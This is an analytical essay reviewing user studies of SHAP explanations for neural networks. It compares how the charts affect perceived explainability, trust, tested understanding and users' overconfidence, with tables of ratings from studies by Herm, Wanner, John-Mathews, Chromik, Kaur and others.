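Supporters of SHAP expect user studies to show that its charts make a neural network seem better explained and increase trust in its accuracy. Rudin could accept that ratings rise and still see a danger, because people may trust a model they have misunderstood. Researchers who judge explanations by the decisions they lead to would give higher ratings alone no weight.

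The positions also differ on whether people who rate an explanation highly understand the model better. Supporters need this to be true for satisfaction to lead to appropriate trust. Rudin's argument suggests that a chart can feel complete while leaving out part of the model. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task, people trusted one of the two explanations more but predicted the AI's output equally well with both.

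Supporters of SHAP expect people to make better decisions with a network and SHAP than with the network alone. Rudin expects people to decide better with a model they can read, while Fok and Weld expect little improvement from either SHAP or a readable model unless the user can check the answer.

If SHAP falls short, the problem may be how its explanations are presented, in which case plainer text or some training should help. Rudin would reply that a new layout cannot supply what the explanation leaves out. Miller would change what the software presents, because even a clearer defence of a single recommendation does not give the doctor the case for the alternatives.

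## Whether SHAP makes a neural network seem explainable and accurate

Much of the dispute about SHAP starts from a graph that shows more accurate types of model as less explainable. Herm and colleagues combined several published versions of this graph into one. In the combined version, linear regression is the least accurate and most explainable model. Decision trees come next, then support vector machines (SVMs, which draw a boundary between classes of cases), then ensembles such as random forests, and finally deep neural networks, which are the most accurate and least explainable.

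Rudin disputes the graph's claims about accuracy. Its claims about explainability have a different weakness, because researchers placed the models by judging their structure and did not ask users. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, gives a typical reason for the placement. It says people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so they can understand a short list of rules but not a forest of several hundred trees. The people who receive the predictions may judge explainability differently. If SHAP does what its supporters hope, they should rate a network with SHAP as much more explainable than one without it, although both are equally accurate.

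### Low stakes and high stakes

The group around Herm and Jonas Wanner first tested the graph in 2021, using five models without SHAP or any other added explanation. The results show how a neural network without SHAP compares with the other models. *Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Makers* (Wanner, 2021) describes the experiment, which had 151 usable responses from people recruited online. About half of them had no experience with AI.

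One group of participants saw models that identified the species of an iris flower and models that detected faulty semiconductors. The other group saw models that predicted the quality of a wine and the remaining life of a jet engine. Each group had a low-stakes and a high-stakes case. Participants imagined being an employee who had to make the decision, and learned how serious an error would be. They read a description of each algorithm, saw a picture of a specific prediction and rated the model's explainability from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

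| Model | Iris species (low stakes) | Faulty semiconductors (high stakes) | Wine quality (low stakes) | Engine life (high stakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.30 | 3.04 | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Decision tree | 3.53 | 3.34 | 3.17 | 3.41 |
| SVM | 3.29 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 3.03 |
| Random forest | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Neural network | 3.07 | 3.25 | 2.92 | 2.95 |

The network was the most accurate model in all four cases. Its ratings averaged 3.05, against 3.36 for both the decision tree and the random forest. That gap is small relative to the standard deviation of each model's ratings, which was about 0.9. Linear regression averaged 3.11, so people rated it and the network almost the same, though the two are at opposite ends of the curve.

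Wanner and his co-authors concluded that people's preferences shift towards more complex models as the stakes rise. The classification cases give this some support. From the flower case to the semiconductor case, the network's rating rose from 3.07 to 3.25, while linear regression's fell from 3.30 to 3.04. In the other group, the network's rating barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.95. The researchers also write that the network outscored linear regression and the SVM on jet engines, but in their table it has the lowest score of the three.

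The cases differed in complexity as well as stakes. The flower data have four features, while the semiconductor data come from more than 590 sensors. A linear model with four weights is easier to understand than one with 590, regardless of the stakes. To isolate the effect of the stakes, a study could show all participants the same data and pictures, but tell half of them that the predictions were for a training exercise and the other half that they would determine a patient's treatment.

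The same group's follow-up, *A social evaluation of the perceived goodness of explainability in machine learning* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2022), covered six algorithms and again four datasets. It found that ratings of explainability depended on the type of problem and correlated strongly with trustworthiness. That correlation is equally consistent with good explanations building trust, with people rating a model as more explainable because they already trust it, and with some participants giving high ratings to everything.

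### Medical students rate five bare models

In a 2022 study of medical data, Herm and colleagues recruited medical students online to rate five models from 1 to 7. After exclusions, 100 students had rated models for the heart-disease table and 101 had rated models for finding tumours in brain scans.

| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating |
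|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| SVM | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

These ratings do not follow the curve either. Students rated both tree-based models as better explained than linear regression on each dataset, although linear regression should have come first. Herm and colleagues describe three groups, with the trees and forests at the top, linear regression and the SVM in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom. Linear regression was also the least accurate model, so the middle group is not a compromise between the other two.

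How much explainability a hospital gives up for accuracy depends on the data. On the heart table, replacing the decision tree with the neural network raises accuracy by 10.6 percentage points and lowers the explainability rating by four points. On the scans, it raises accuracy by 31.5 percentage points and lowers the rating by two. The heart table has only 303 patients, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the network and any model except linear regression. A hospital with data like the heart table would have good reason to follow Rudin's advice and keep the tree.

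About 55 percent of the scans show no tumour, so a program that always answered "no tumour" would be right 55 percent of the time. Linear regression was less accurate than that, and the decision tree was barely more accurate. Yet the students, who did not know the accuracy figures, rated both above the network. Herm and colleagues therefore advise organisations to set a minimum accuracy first and compare explainability only among the models that reach it.

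The students also seem to have judged the picture they were shown more than the model itself. INSEAD Knowledge counts random forests as black boxes, but the students' rating of the random forest, which contained 100 trees, did not differ significantly from their rating of the single tree. Herm and colleagues suspect that this was because they had not shown the students all the trees.

The SVM is a similar case. Herm and colleagues say it was rated much like linear regression because both can be shown as a list of weights, one for each input. For linear regression, that list is the entire model. But the type of SVM they trained classifies a patient by similarity to selected past patients and has no fixed weight for blood pressure or age, so a list of weights could only approximate it. Students gave the two models almost the same rating on the heart table, 3.5 and 4, despite this difference.

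The high rating for the tree is easier to justify. The tree had five or six levels of questions, so a doctor explaining one patient's prediction follows a single path of at most six questions. The whole tree is harder to take in, because a tree with six levels can end in up to 64 places, well beyond the limit of seven nodes.

In another study in Wanner's dissertation, an augmented network achieved the best result, ahead of the decision tree. This suggests that an augmented network can score above the middle group, even though a SHAP chart for tables of patient data looks more like the list of weights, which scored around 4, than like a tree, which scored 6.

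Herm and colleagues chose students partly because experienced health professionals can be strongly biased about medical AI, so senior doctors might rate every model differently than the students did. The study also recorded a first impression with no time limit, and a doctor's opinion of the same display could improve or worsen after seeing it every day under pressure.

### Adding an explanation to the network

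In a second experiment, 98 medical students rated explanations of the brain-scan network. They saw a scan, the network's decision, an explanation and a short text about it. Only the explanation changed, while the network stayed the same.

| Type of explanation | What it shows | Median rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The decision without an explanation | 2 | 1.13 |
| "How" | Areas that matter to the trained network in general | 3 | 1.94 |
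| "How-to" | How changing the scan would change the decision | 4 | 1.19 |
| "Why-not" | Areas of this scan that did not matter to the decision | 5 | 1.87 |
| "Why" | Areas of this scan that mattered to the decision | 6 | 1.43 |
| "What-else" | Similar scans and the network's decisions on them | 6 | 1.35 |

Each of the five explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation. The type of explanation accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in the ratings, and chance and differences between students account for the rest.

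"Why" is the closest of these to a SHAP heat map, since both mark the parts of a scan that influenced one decision. The article's main text does not name SHAP or any other method as the source of the images, and the students saw the important areas marked in white instead of SHAP's usual red and blue. The rating of 6 is therefore evidence about the broader family of explanations that includes SHAP. A SHAP map takes more effort to read, because the reader has to keep track of two colours that may be scattered across the scan.

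This result is still encouraging for supporters of SHAP. With a "why" explanation, the network's median rating of 6 was higher than any bare model's on the scans and equal to the decision tree's on the heart table. The ratings come from different groups of students, but each group gave the bare network a 2, which suggests they used the scale similarly. A network can evidently seem as well explained as a popular interpretable model and still read 89.5 percent of scans correctly.

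It is less clear what the students valued in the "why" explanation. Herm and colleagues think it did well because it pointed directly at the tumour and supported the students' own impression of its size and position. A radiologist who knew nothing about the network could give the same help with reading the scan by circling the tumour by hand. The researchers studied which explanations people prefer, regardless of whether the explanations describe the model correctly. Students could have given the same score of 6 to a map that marked the tumour even if the network had relied on something else.

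The study's design also explains part of the increase. Every student rated all six versions, and the version without an explanation showed a box stating that there was no visualisation. Students would give that box a low rating for how well it explained a decision, especially after seeing a highlighted tumour. The differences between the explanations are more informative. The general "how" map scored only one point higher than no explanation, and students disagreed about it more than about any other version.

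Lawyers in the study by State and colleagues reacted in much the same way to the global SHAP plot. A person deciding one case apparently wants to know about that case, which favours force plots and waterfall plots over charts of average importance, at least if the aim is a high rating.

Herm and colleagues attribute the order of the ratings to effort, since students preferred explanations they could take in quickly. Herm's later dissertation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (2023), supports this. He measured the mental load that different types of explanation place on users, and explanations of individual predictions again did best. An explanation that takes little effort helps a busy doctor, but it may also get a high rating because users didn't examine it closely, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected in their experiment.

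### A randomised trial of SHAP

Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP more directly in *Explanation matters*, a randomised controlled trial on fraud detection in which people compared signatures and tried to spot forgeries. SHAP had a statistically significant effect on perceived explainability, but the effect was small, which surprised the researchers.

This is far from the four-point increase among the medical students, and the studies' different designs may explain much of the difference. In a typical randomised trial, each participant sees only one version of the system, so someone shown a recommendation without an explanation doesn't know what is missing and may find it adequately explained. The medical students could compare six versions, which probably widened the gaps between their ratings of each.

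The trial is the better guide to what happens at work when employees have never used the system without SHAP. New bank employees given a fraud detector that already has SHAP charts, for example, have nothing to compare it with. If the bank instead adds the charts to a detector its staff have used for years, they will notice the change, much as the students did, so the students' results are the better guide.

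The tasks also differed, so the same general kind of explanation could help one reader and puzzle another. A medical student knows what a tumour looks like, so she can recognise what a white patch over one is marking. Marks on a signature show a layperson which strokes influenced the model, but she may have no idea why a particular stroke suggests a forgery.

Hamm and colleagues found that perceived explainability was significantly related to hedonic factors, meaning how pleasant or enjoyable people found the system. An attractive chart may make people feel that they have received a better explanation, or people may enjoy a system more once they feel they can follow it. The researchers looked at this relationship only after the experiment, so later work still needs to test it as a hypothesis.

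### Ratings without a comparison

Some evaluations don't compare versions of a system. For example, the BMW survey by Haas and colleagues asked staff whether the explanation had increased their trust. To answer, they had to imagine how much they would have trusted the same system without the explanation. The small effect in the signature trial is a reason to doubt that people can judge this well.

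The earlier experiments show that a score is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a hospital shows its doctors a network with SHAP and gets a median rating of 4 out of 7. That is clearly better than the 2 that medical students gave a bare network, but it is below the 6 they gave to similar scans, and by that comparison the hospital chose the wrong explanation. Bare networks do not always score so low. In Wanner's experiment they averaged 3.05 out of 5, near the middle of the scale, so a hospital whose doctors rated a network with SHAP at 3.5 out of 5 could not tell whether SHAP had contributed anything.

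Surveys of specialists also tend to be small, because specialists are scarce and busy. If 12 cardiologists rated an explanation, and their ratings varied as much as the students' ratings of the "why" map, the margin of error around their average would be about 0.9 points either way on the seven-point scale. With five doctors it would be about 1.8 points, so an average rating of 6 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 4.2 to 7. The doctors might also be unrepresentative, because those who volunteer to assess an AI system may like such systems more than their colleagues do.

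Even without a comparison group, a survey like this is useful to the hospital if most of the doctors reject a chart or several of them cannot find the patient's age on it. Low ratings are more informative than high ones because politeness and the appeal of a new tool raise ratings, while doctors have fewer reasons to call a helpful chart useless.

### Whether an explained network seems more accurate

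A SHAP chart could also change how accurate people think a network is. A doctor who sees that a network relied on age and blood pressure may find this sensible, conclude that its prediction is probably right, and so think the network is more accurate than she would have without the chart.

Herm and colleagues also suggest an influence in the other direction, a halo effect that may have led some people who expected a model to perform well to rate its explanation higher. The group suggested the same effect in 2021, after finding that participants rated bare networks, which have no readable structure, about as explainable as linear regression and SVMs. It remains a conjecture because the researchers did not ask participants to estimate how often each model was right. The medical results are slight evidence against it, because a strong halo effect for neural networks should have lifted the bare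 network above last place. But 44 percent of the students in the heart study had no experience with AI and may not have expected a neural network to do well.

The signature trial comes closer to the question because it also measured perceived usefulness. Hamm and colleagues found that people who considered the system well explained trusted it more and found it much more useful. But SHAP itself has only a weak effect on how well explained the system seems, which limits how much it can raise perceived usefulness this way. For example, if adding SHAP raised perceived explainability by 0.2 points, and each extra point went with 0.6 points of perceived usefulness, the resulting gain in perceived usefulness would be only 0.12 points.

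The second step is also less certain than the first, because the researchers could randomly assign who received SHAP but not who found the system well explained. Those who did may have been more interested in the task or more favourable to AI from the start, which could also have raised their ratings of usefulness. Usefulness is also broader than accuracy. A fraud analyst might find an explained system useful because it shows her where to look on a signature, even if she thinks it is no more accurate than before.

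Other work by the same research group suggests why perceived performance deserves attention. Wanner found that when people had to weigh up the factors in choosing an AI system, performance mattered most, and explainability and effort were secondary. This seemed to contradict the common assumption that people reject systems they cannot understand, so he and his colleagues studied acceptance more broadly in industrial maintenance, where staff have to decide, for instance, whether to stop a machine because a system predicts that it will fail.

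That study extended a standard model of technology acceptance, which uses questionnaires to relate people's expectations of a system to their willingness to use it. Performance was again very important. Transparency also strongly affected acceptance, as both Wanner and Herm report, but it did so indirectly. People who found the system transparent differed in some other attitude, and that attitude made them more willing to use it.

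Expected performance is one attitude that could form this link. The standard model includes how much people expect a system to help them do their job, and a technician who can see why a system predicts a failure may expect more help from it. Explainability could then matter a good deal even to people who say they choose systems for their performance. But such a model only relates questionnaire answers to one another, so the influence could also run the other way. A technician who already expects a system to work well may be more willing to call it transparent, which would be the halo effect that Herm and colleagues suspected.

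An experiment can separate these possibilities by varying the explanation. In *White, Grey, Black*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing experts' confidence in a black box, an augmented system and an interpretable one. In an experiment of this kind in Wanner's dissertation, people became more confident in their own decisions after receiving the system's recommendation, but the researchers could not establish any difference between the levels of explanation. The recommendation seems to account for most of this increase, though the experiment might have missed a small effect of the explanation. Confidence in one's own decision is also different from belief in the system's accuracy.

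Researchers could measure that belief directly by randomly assigning people to see a network's predictions with or without SHAP, then asking how many of the next 100 predictions they expect to be correct. Telling half of each group the network's measured accuracy would also test the halo effect. If people who are told that the network is accurate rate the same SHAP chart more highly than people who aren't, knowing the accuracy influences perceived explainability. SHAP influences perceived accuracy if, among people who aren't told the accuracy, those who see SHAP give higher estimates.

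If SHAP charts raise people's estimates of a network's accuracy, those estimates could become more or less accurate. Suppose doctors expect a network to read 75 of 100 scans correctly without SHAP charts, and 85 after seeing them. If the network reads 89 correctly, the charts have brought their estimate closer to the truth. If the hospital then buys a different scanner and the network reads only 65 correctly, the same charts could lead the doctors to overestimate by 20 scans instead of 10.

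## Whether users who find SHAP clear understand the model

SHAP can raise ratings of how well a neural network is explained. Those ratings could correlate with tested understanding in two ways. First, explanations with higher average ratings might also lead to higher average test scores. A hospital could then choose a display by asking its doctors which one they find clearest. Second, the individual doctors who rate a chart highly might be the ones who understand it. The hospital could then accept a doctor's own opinion that she is ready to use the system. Evidence for one correlation is not evidence for the other. Even if doctors who see SHAP give higher ratings and get better scores than doctors who see the network without an explanation, the SHAP users who give the highest ratings could be the ones who understand it least.

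### Ratings and test scores for six displays

Herm, Wanner and colleagues (2021) report the result most favourable to SHAP in *I Don't Get It, but It Seems Valid!*. They recruited 165 people online and gave each person one of three scenarios. Models predicted the quality of a Portuguese red wine in the low-stakes scenario, the next day's sales at a German bakery chain in the medium-stakes scenario, and how long a jet engine would keep working in the high-stakes scenario, where an error could kill people.

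Participants saw a prediction from each of six models, including a neural network without an explanation and a neural network with SHAP. The SHAP version showed the average importance of each feature and a force plot for the prediction. The researchers asked participants to assume that all the models performed about equally well. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the explanations were good. They then picked the display they preferred and answered six questions about it.

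Two of the questions tested retention, for example by asking whether pH had a significant influence on the wine's quality compared with the other features. Two tested transfer, the ability to apply the information to a new task, such as explaining how the sulphate level affected this wine compared with others. The last two tested recall by asking participants to fill in words deleted from a sentence they had read at the start of the survey.

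Herm's dissertation gives the full results in the chapter *Investigation of Explainability and Comprehensibility in (X)AI-based DSSs*. Each cell below shows the median rating, the share of correct answers and the number of people who took the test with that display.

| Display | Wine (low stakes) | Bakery (medium stakes) | Jet engine (high stakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 4 / 34% / 8 | 3 / 60% / 7 | 3 / 42% / 2 |
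| Neural network with SHAP | 6 / 81% / 14 | 6 / 91% / 14 | 5 / 90% / 22 |
| Random forest | 5 / 67% / 3 | 6 / 71% / 8 | 5 / 80% / 9 |
| Decision tree | 5 / 79% / 12 | 5 / 77% / 11 | 4 / 58% / 2 |
| SVM | 5 / 55% / 12 | 5 / 75% / 2 | 5 / 69% / 9 |
| Linear regression | 5 / 67% / 6 | 5 / 71% / 11 | 5 / 70% / 13 |

The shares are averages across the six questions. For the bakery scenario, the chapter reports overall scores of 38 percent for the SVM and 73 percent for the tree, which do not match its figures for the individual questions.

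The network with SHAP had the best test score in every scenario, and no display was rated higher. Across the six displays, average ratings and average scores had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations calculated from the table are about 0.86 for wine, 0.76 for the bakery and 0.89 for the engine.

These correlations depend heavily on the two versions of the network. People rated the bare network worst and did worst with it, and they rated the network with SHAP best and did best with it. Among the other four models, the correlation between overall ratings and scores is about 0.02. People had equal overall test scores with the random forest and the decision tree, although they rated the forest highest of the four and the tree lowest. The ratings could therefore be used to identify a display that explained almost nothing, but not to rank displays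 that all explained something.

In the jet engine scenario, ratings also did not reflect a difference in how many questions people answered correctly. SHAP's median rating fell to 5, the same as for the forest, the SVM and linear regression. But people who used SHAP answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 to 80 percent for those who used the other three.

A more serious problem is that people chose which display they were tested on, so the groups may have differed from the start. Someone who prefers a bare network to five more informative displays may not be paying much attention, which would lower the bare network's score. People who are good at reading charts may have chosen SHAP. Also, only two people took the jet engine test with the bare network and two with the decision tree, so one person's answer could change the score on a question by 50 percentage points.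 Herm and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for reliable statistical tests.

The correlation also compares displays, so it does not show whether the people who liked SHAP most understood it best. That is hard to find out from this study, because it tested people only on the display they preferred, and few who disliked SHAP would have chosen it.

### Knowing the answer without knowing the model

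The pH question is about wine, but a SHAP chart shows how pH affected a network's prediction about wine. A wine merchant could answer correctly from experience, without the chart. Someone who knows nothing about wine could read the answer off the chart but not from a picture of a bare network, which contains nothing about pH. The gap between 81 and 34 percent therefore depends partly on whether the display contained the answer. It is good evidence that people can find information on a SHAP chart, but weaker evidence that they understand the network.

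Understanding the problem and understanding the model have different practical results only when the model makes a mistake. A doctor who understands the disease may see that a patient is seriously ill. If she also understands the network, she can foresee that it will classify this patient as healthy, and she will know not to be reassured.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether people found SHAP clear and whether they understood the model. They trained a small neural network to sort Boston apartments into low, medium and high prices, with 93 percent accuracy. The participants had backgrounds in machine learning or data science. Twenty-two saw SHAP explanations, calculated with KernelSHAP, and 24 saw LIME explanations. In a trial run, people had answered from what they already believed about things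 like crime rates, so the researchers replaced the names of the five features with F1 to F5.

In one task, participants studied explanations for three apartments and then predicted the network's output for two others, both of which the network had put in the wrong price class. Of the SHAP users' 44 answers, 15 were correct, 20 were wrong and nine were "I do not know". Random guessing among the three classes would also have produced about 15 correct answers. Yet 15 of the 22 SHAP users tended to identify the apartment's true price class. They had learned something about apartment prices from the charts, but could not tell when the network would get a price wrong.

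The researchers then showed the participants explanations of other apartments, including some that the network had misclassified and some near the border between two classes. Correct predictions rose to 23 out of 44. Part of this gain could come from practice, since the participants were answering the same questions about the same two apartments.

### What a chart shows and what readers add

A SHAP chart can give a good answer to one question about a prediction but not to another. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured ratings and understanding for three kinds of question. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a 26-month loan of 1,500 euros, and randomly assigned 100 to each of four groups.

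One group received no explanation. Another saw a table of points from a simple linear model, which approved any application with more than 210 points. The other two groups saw explanations of a decision by a small neural network. One saw a chart of Shapley values, with a green bar for each feature that had helped the application and a red bar for each that had counted against it. The other saw a counterfactual explanation of how much they would have had to change the loan's amount or duration to get it. The two models performed about equally well, and John-Mathews picked an applicant for whom both would have produced the same Shapley explanation.

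Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, whether they understood the algorithm, whether they could change their application to get the loan, and whether they could predict the decision on another application. They then answered two test questions on each point. Each cell below shows the average rating, then the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Ability | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactual |
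|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | 4.06 / 1.06 | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.45 / 1.52 | 3.98 / 1.16 |
| Changing the outcome | 3.97 / 0.49 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.86 / 1.05 |
| Predicting other decisions | 3.93 / 0.78 | 5.02 / 1.22 | 4.31 / 0.80 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

People who saw the Shapley chart did best in the test of understanding the decision, but rated their understanding lower than people who saw the points table. The test suited the chart. For example, one question was whether spending 4 percent of income on repayments had counted for or against the applicant. The colour of a bar in the chart shows this directly. With the points table, the applicant would see that 4 percent earned 36 points and have to compare this with the points for other percentages.

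The chart misled people about changing the outcome, because it raised their ratings by about half a point but their test score was almost the same as with no explanation. A bar for the loan amount shows whether 1,500 euros helped or hurt, but not what would happen if the applicant asked for a different amount. The right answer in the test was to raise the request to 3,500 euros, which most people would probably not guess. This may be why the group without an explanation averaged only 0.49 correct answers, when choosing at random between the two suggested changes would have averaged 1.

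The pattern was similar for predicting other decisions. The chart raised people's ratings of themselves from 3.93 to 4.31 out of 7, but their test scores only from 0.78 to 0.80 out of 2. The evidence that they overrated themselves is that the chart raised their ratings but barely improved their answers. A rating of 4.31 can't be called too high by itself, because the ratings and test scores have no common unit.

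These results support Rudin's preference for interpretable models, since the points table did better than the Shapley chart on two of the three tests and had higher ratings on all three. But the table covered only six features, fit on one page, and contained the answer to every test question. A table of 60 features might be much harder to use. Some of the wrong answers may also come from inattention, even though John-Mathews removed people who failed an attention check. Applicants given the counterfactual explanation could see which changes to the amount and duration would succeed, yet they averaged only 1.05 out of 2 on questions about those changes.

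The counterfactual group was also worse at predicting other decisions than people who got no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew the group's attention to the two features it mentioned and away from the other four.

A later experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants were in the UK, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. One of the four explanations was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. It resembled a global SHAP plot, but the researchers calculated it from the models' own structure, so a faulty approximation could not have caused any misreading.

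For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important feature. Its bars showed the size of each feature's influence but not its direction, so participants could not infer from it whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

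Participants were right about 68 percent of the statements that could be judged from the bar chart, compared with 53 percent for counterfactuals and 50 percent for the raw model. They did best, at 85 percent, with a map of how the prediction changes when two features vary. For statements that could not be judged from the explanation, they did best with counterfactuals, but only 39 percent correctly answered "cannot infer". They did significantly worse with the other three explanations, including the bar chart.

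Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to misinterpret. The raw model was the hardest explanation to read, but people were not significantly better at recognising what it left out than what the bar chart left out. The participants who understood the settled statements best also did about as well as everyone else on the unsettled ones, so good comprehension didn't make an individual more likely to misinterpret the explanation.

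The findings on confidence are more useful for interpreting a rating. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly, but when it didn't, the reverse was true. Participants also found the bar chart and the map easier to understand than the other two explanations and agreed more strongly that they were "sufficiently detailed". The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has a similar item on detail, and a high score on it can mean either that the explanation has everything the reader needs or that the reader hasn't noticed what is missing.

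A SHAP chart for one patient does show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, so it avoids the mistake in that example. But it leaves other questions open, such as what the network would predict if a drug lowered the patient's blood pressure. A doctor who is confident about which feature has the longest bar is probably right, but if the chart were her only source, her confidence about how the drug would change the prediction would be a reason for concern.

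### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found the same kind of overconfidence in 2002. People rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena lower after having to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

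SHAP seems likely to produce this illusion, because it attaches a number to every feature but hides the interactions between features. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the idea on a random forest that predicted loan defaults from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red marked the values that raised the predicted risk and blue marked those that lowered it. They could load other requests or make up their own and see how the prediction changed. Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and another 107 took part online on their own.

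Participants repeatedly rated their understanding on the same 1-to-7 scale. Between ratings, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results.

| When they gave the rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
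| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, SHAP raised participants' average rating of their own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. After they saw their results, it fell to 3.64, below the initial rating. By the end, 72 percent of the online participants and 63 percent of the moderated ones rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring SHAP.

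Their test scores gave them good reason to do so. In six of the eight questions, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

It's hard to tell how much of the fall was due to an illusion. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features. Someone could know that credit history matters more than education and still be unable to tell that a risk falls between 61 and 80 percent, so the test required more than many participants had claimed. Poor marks can also discourage people, but that can't explain the moderated group's fall from 4.60 to 3.95, which came after they wrote their explanations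 and before they took any test.

Writing an explanation had little effect on the online participants, perhaps because they made less effort. They explored the SHAP table for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 minutes for the moderated group. They were also more confident in their test answers, although they got fewer right. A busy doctor who reads charts the way the online group did may not discover the limits of her understanding until someone shows her a mistake.

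Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored, and their comments show how some of the errors arose. They all realised that features interact, but often misjudged how much. They tended to remember striking cases and build rules from them. One such rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, left out another feature that had played a part in those cases.

Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without SHAP, so their study can't show whether SHAP improved people's understanding. SHAP may have improved it while people's opinion of their understanding rose faster. The model was also a forest of decision trees, not a neural network, although a network with strong interactions should be at least as hard to summarise from individual charts.

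### Confidence in borderline cases

Jalali and colleagues found that SHAP was harder to understand when the network was close to changing its decision. Doctors need the most help in similar cases, when a patient's predicted risk is close to the point at which they would choose a different treatment. Participants in the study saw explanations of three low-priced apartments, then answered questions about how features affected the network's decision on two more. The network was confident about one of these, and the other was close to the decision boundary, the point at which the network would switch to another price class.

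Participants earned two points for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the clear case to 5.55 for the borderline case. With LIME, the averages were 5.42 for the clear case and 6.00 for the borderline case, and the difference was not significant. The study used only one apartment of each kind, so the two may have differed in other ways that affected the scores.

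The scaling of the charts may explain part of the fall. SHAP adjusts the scale of each chart to fit the contributions it shows, so the bars look long even when every feature contributes little. Several participants complained that this had misled them. They had to read the numbers along the axis to notice that a long bar on one chart stood for a smaller contribution than a short bar on another.

Participants were poor judges of which case had given them trouble. The researchers asked 20 of them, some using SHAP and others LIME, which set of questions had been harder. Fifteen chose the clear case, and none of those fifteen had answered the questions on the borderline case correctly. They had worked on the clear case first, and one said they didn't know how to use the charts until the second case. Familiarity with the charts apparently made the task feel easier without improving their answers.

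At the end of the session, the researchers also asked participants how confident they had been overall. Among SHAP users, those who were more confident or had more data science experience scored higher. Among LIME users, confidence and scores were unrelated. This is some of the best evidence that individuals can judge their own understanding of SHAP, but it comes from 22 technically trained people. They had also just spent about an hour answering questions about the charts, practice that a doctor filling in a questionnaire after her first look at SHAP would not have had.

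### When the explanation is false

If people rate an explanation highly because it helped them understand the model, their ratings should fall when the explanation is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this on 197 people with experience of machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high income. Some participants saw SHAP explanations of boosted trees, and others saw an interpretable model with one curve per feature, the same general design as the Explainable Boosting Machine. For about half of each group, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa.

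People who saw the false charts were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable and that they understood them, but less confident that the model was reasonable. A chart can look absurd because the model is bad or because the chart describes the model wrongly. The participants apparently blamed the model, and they could not have discovered their mistake from the chart. Their doubts had little practical effect, because they considered the model about as ready for use as people with true charts did. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds rated its readiness favourably.

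False charts didn't lower test scores either, which is less surprising given that the tests scored people against the chart. A typical question was which feature was the third most important "according to the explanation system", so someone who read a false chart accurately got full marks but came away with a completely wrong idea of the model. Tests like this measure how well people read the explanation, and they measure understanding of the model only if the explanation is faithful.

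Confidence matched understanding better in the comparison between the two tools. People who used the interpretable model answered more questions correctly than people who used SHAP, were more confident that they understood the charts, and found the work less demanding. They also doubted the model more when the charts were false. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft Research, which developed the Explainable Boosting Machine, so an independent replication would be valuable.

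Before the survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use one of the two tools on data with deliberate faults. They had replaced some ages with the average, 38, mostly to see whether anyone would notice the jump in predicted income at that age, and only four participants did. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six faults, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

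Some participants trusted the tool because of its reputation. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that "they were showing SHAP values for a reason". Another, who was using the interpretable model and could read it directly, still accepted the jump at 38, a data error, as a fact about income, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

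Experience seems to help, since the more experienced data scientists in the survey were less inclined to approve a model with a nonsensical explanation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and similarly found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

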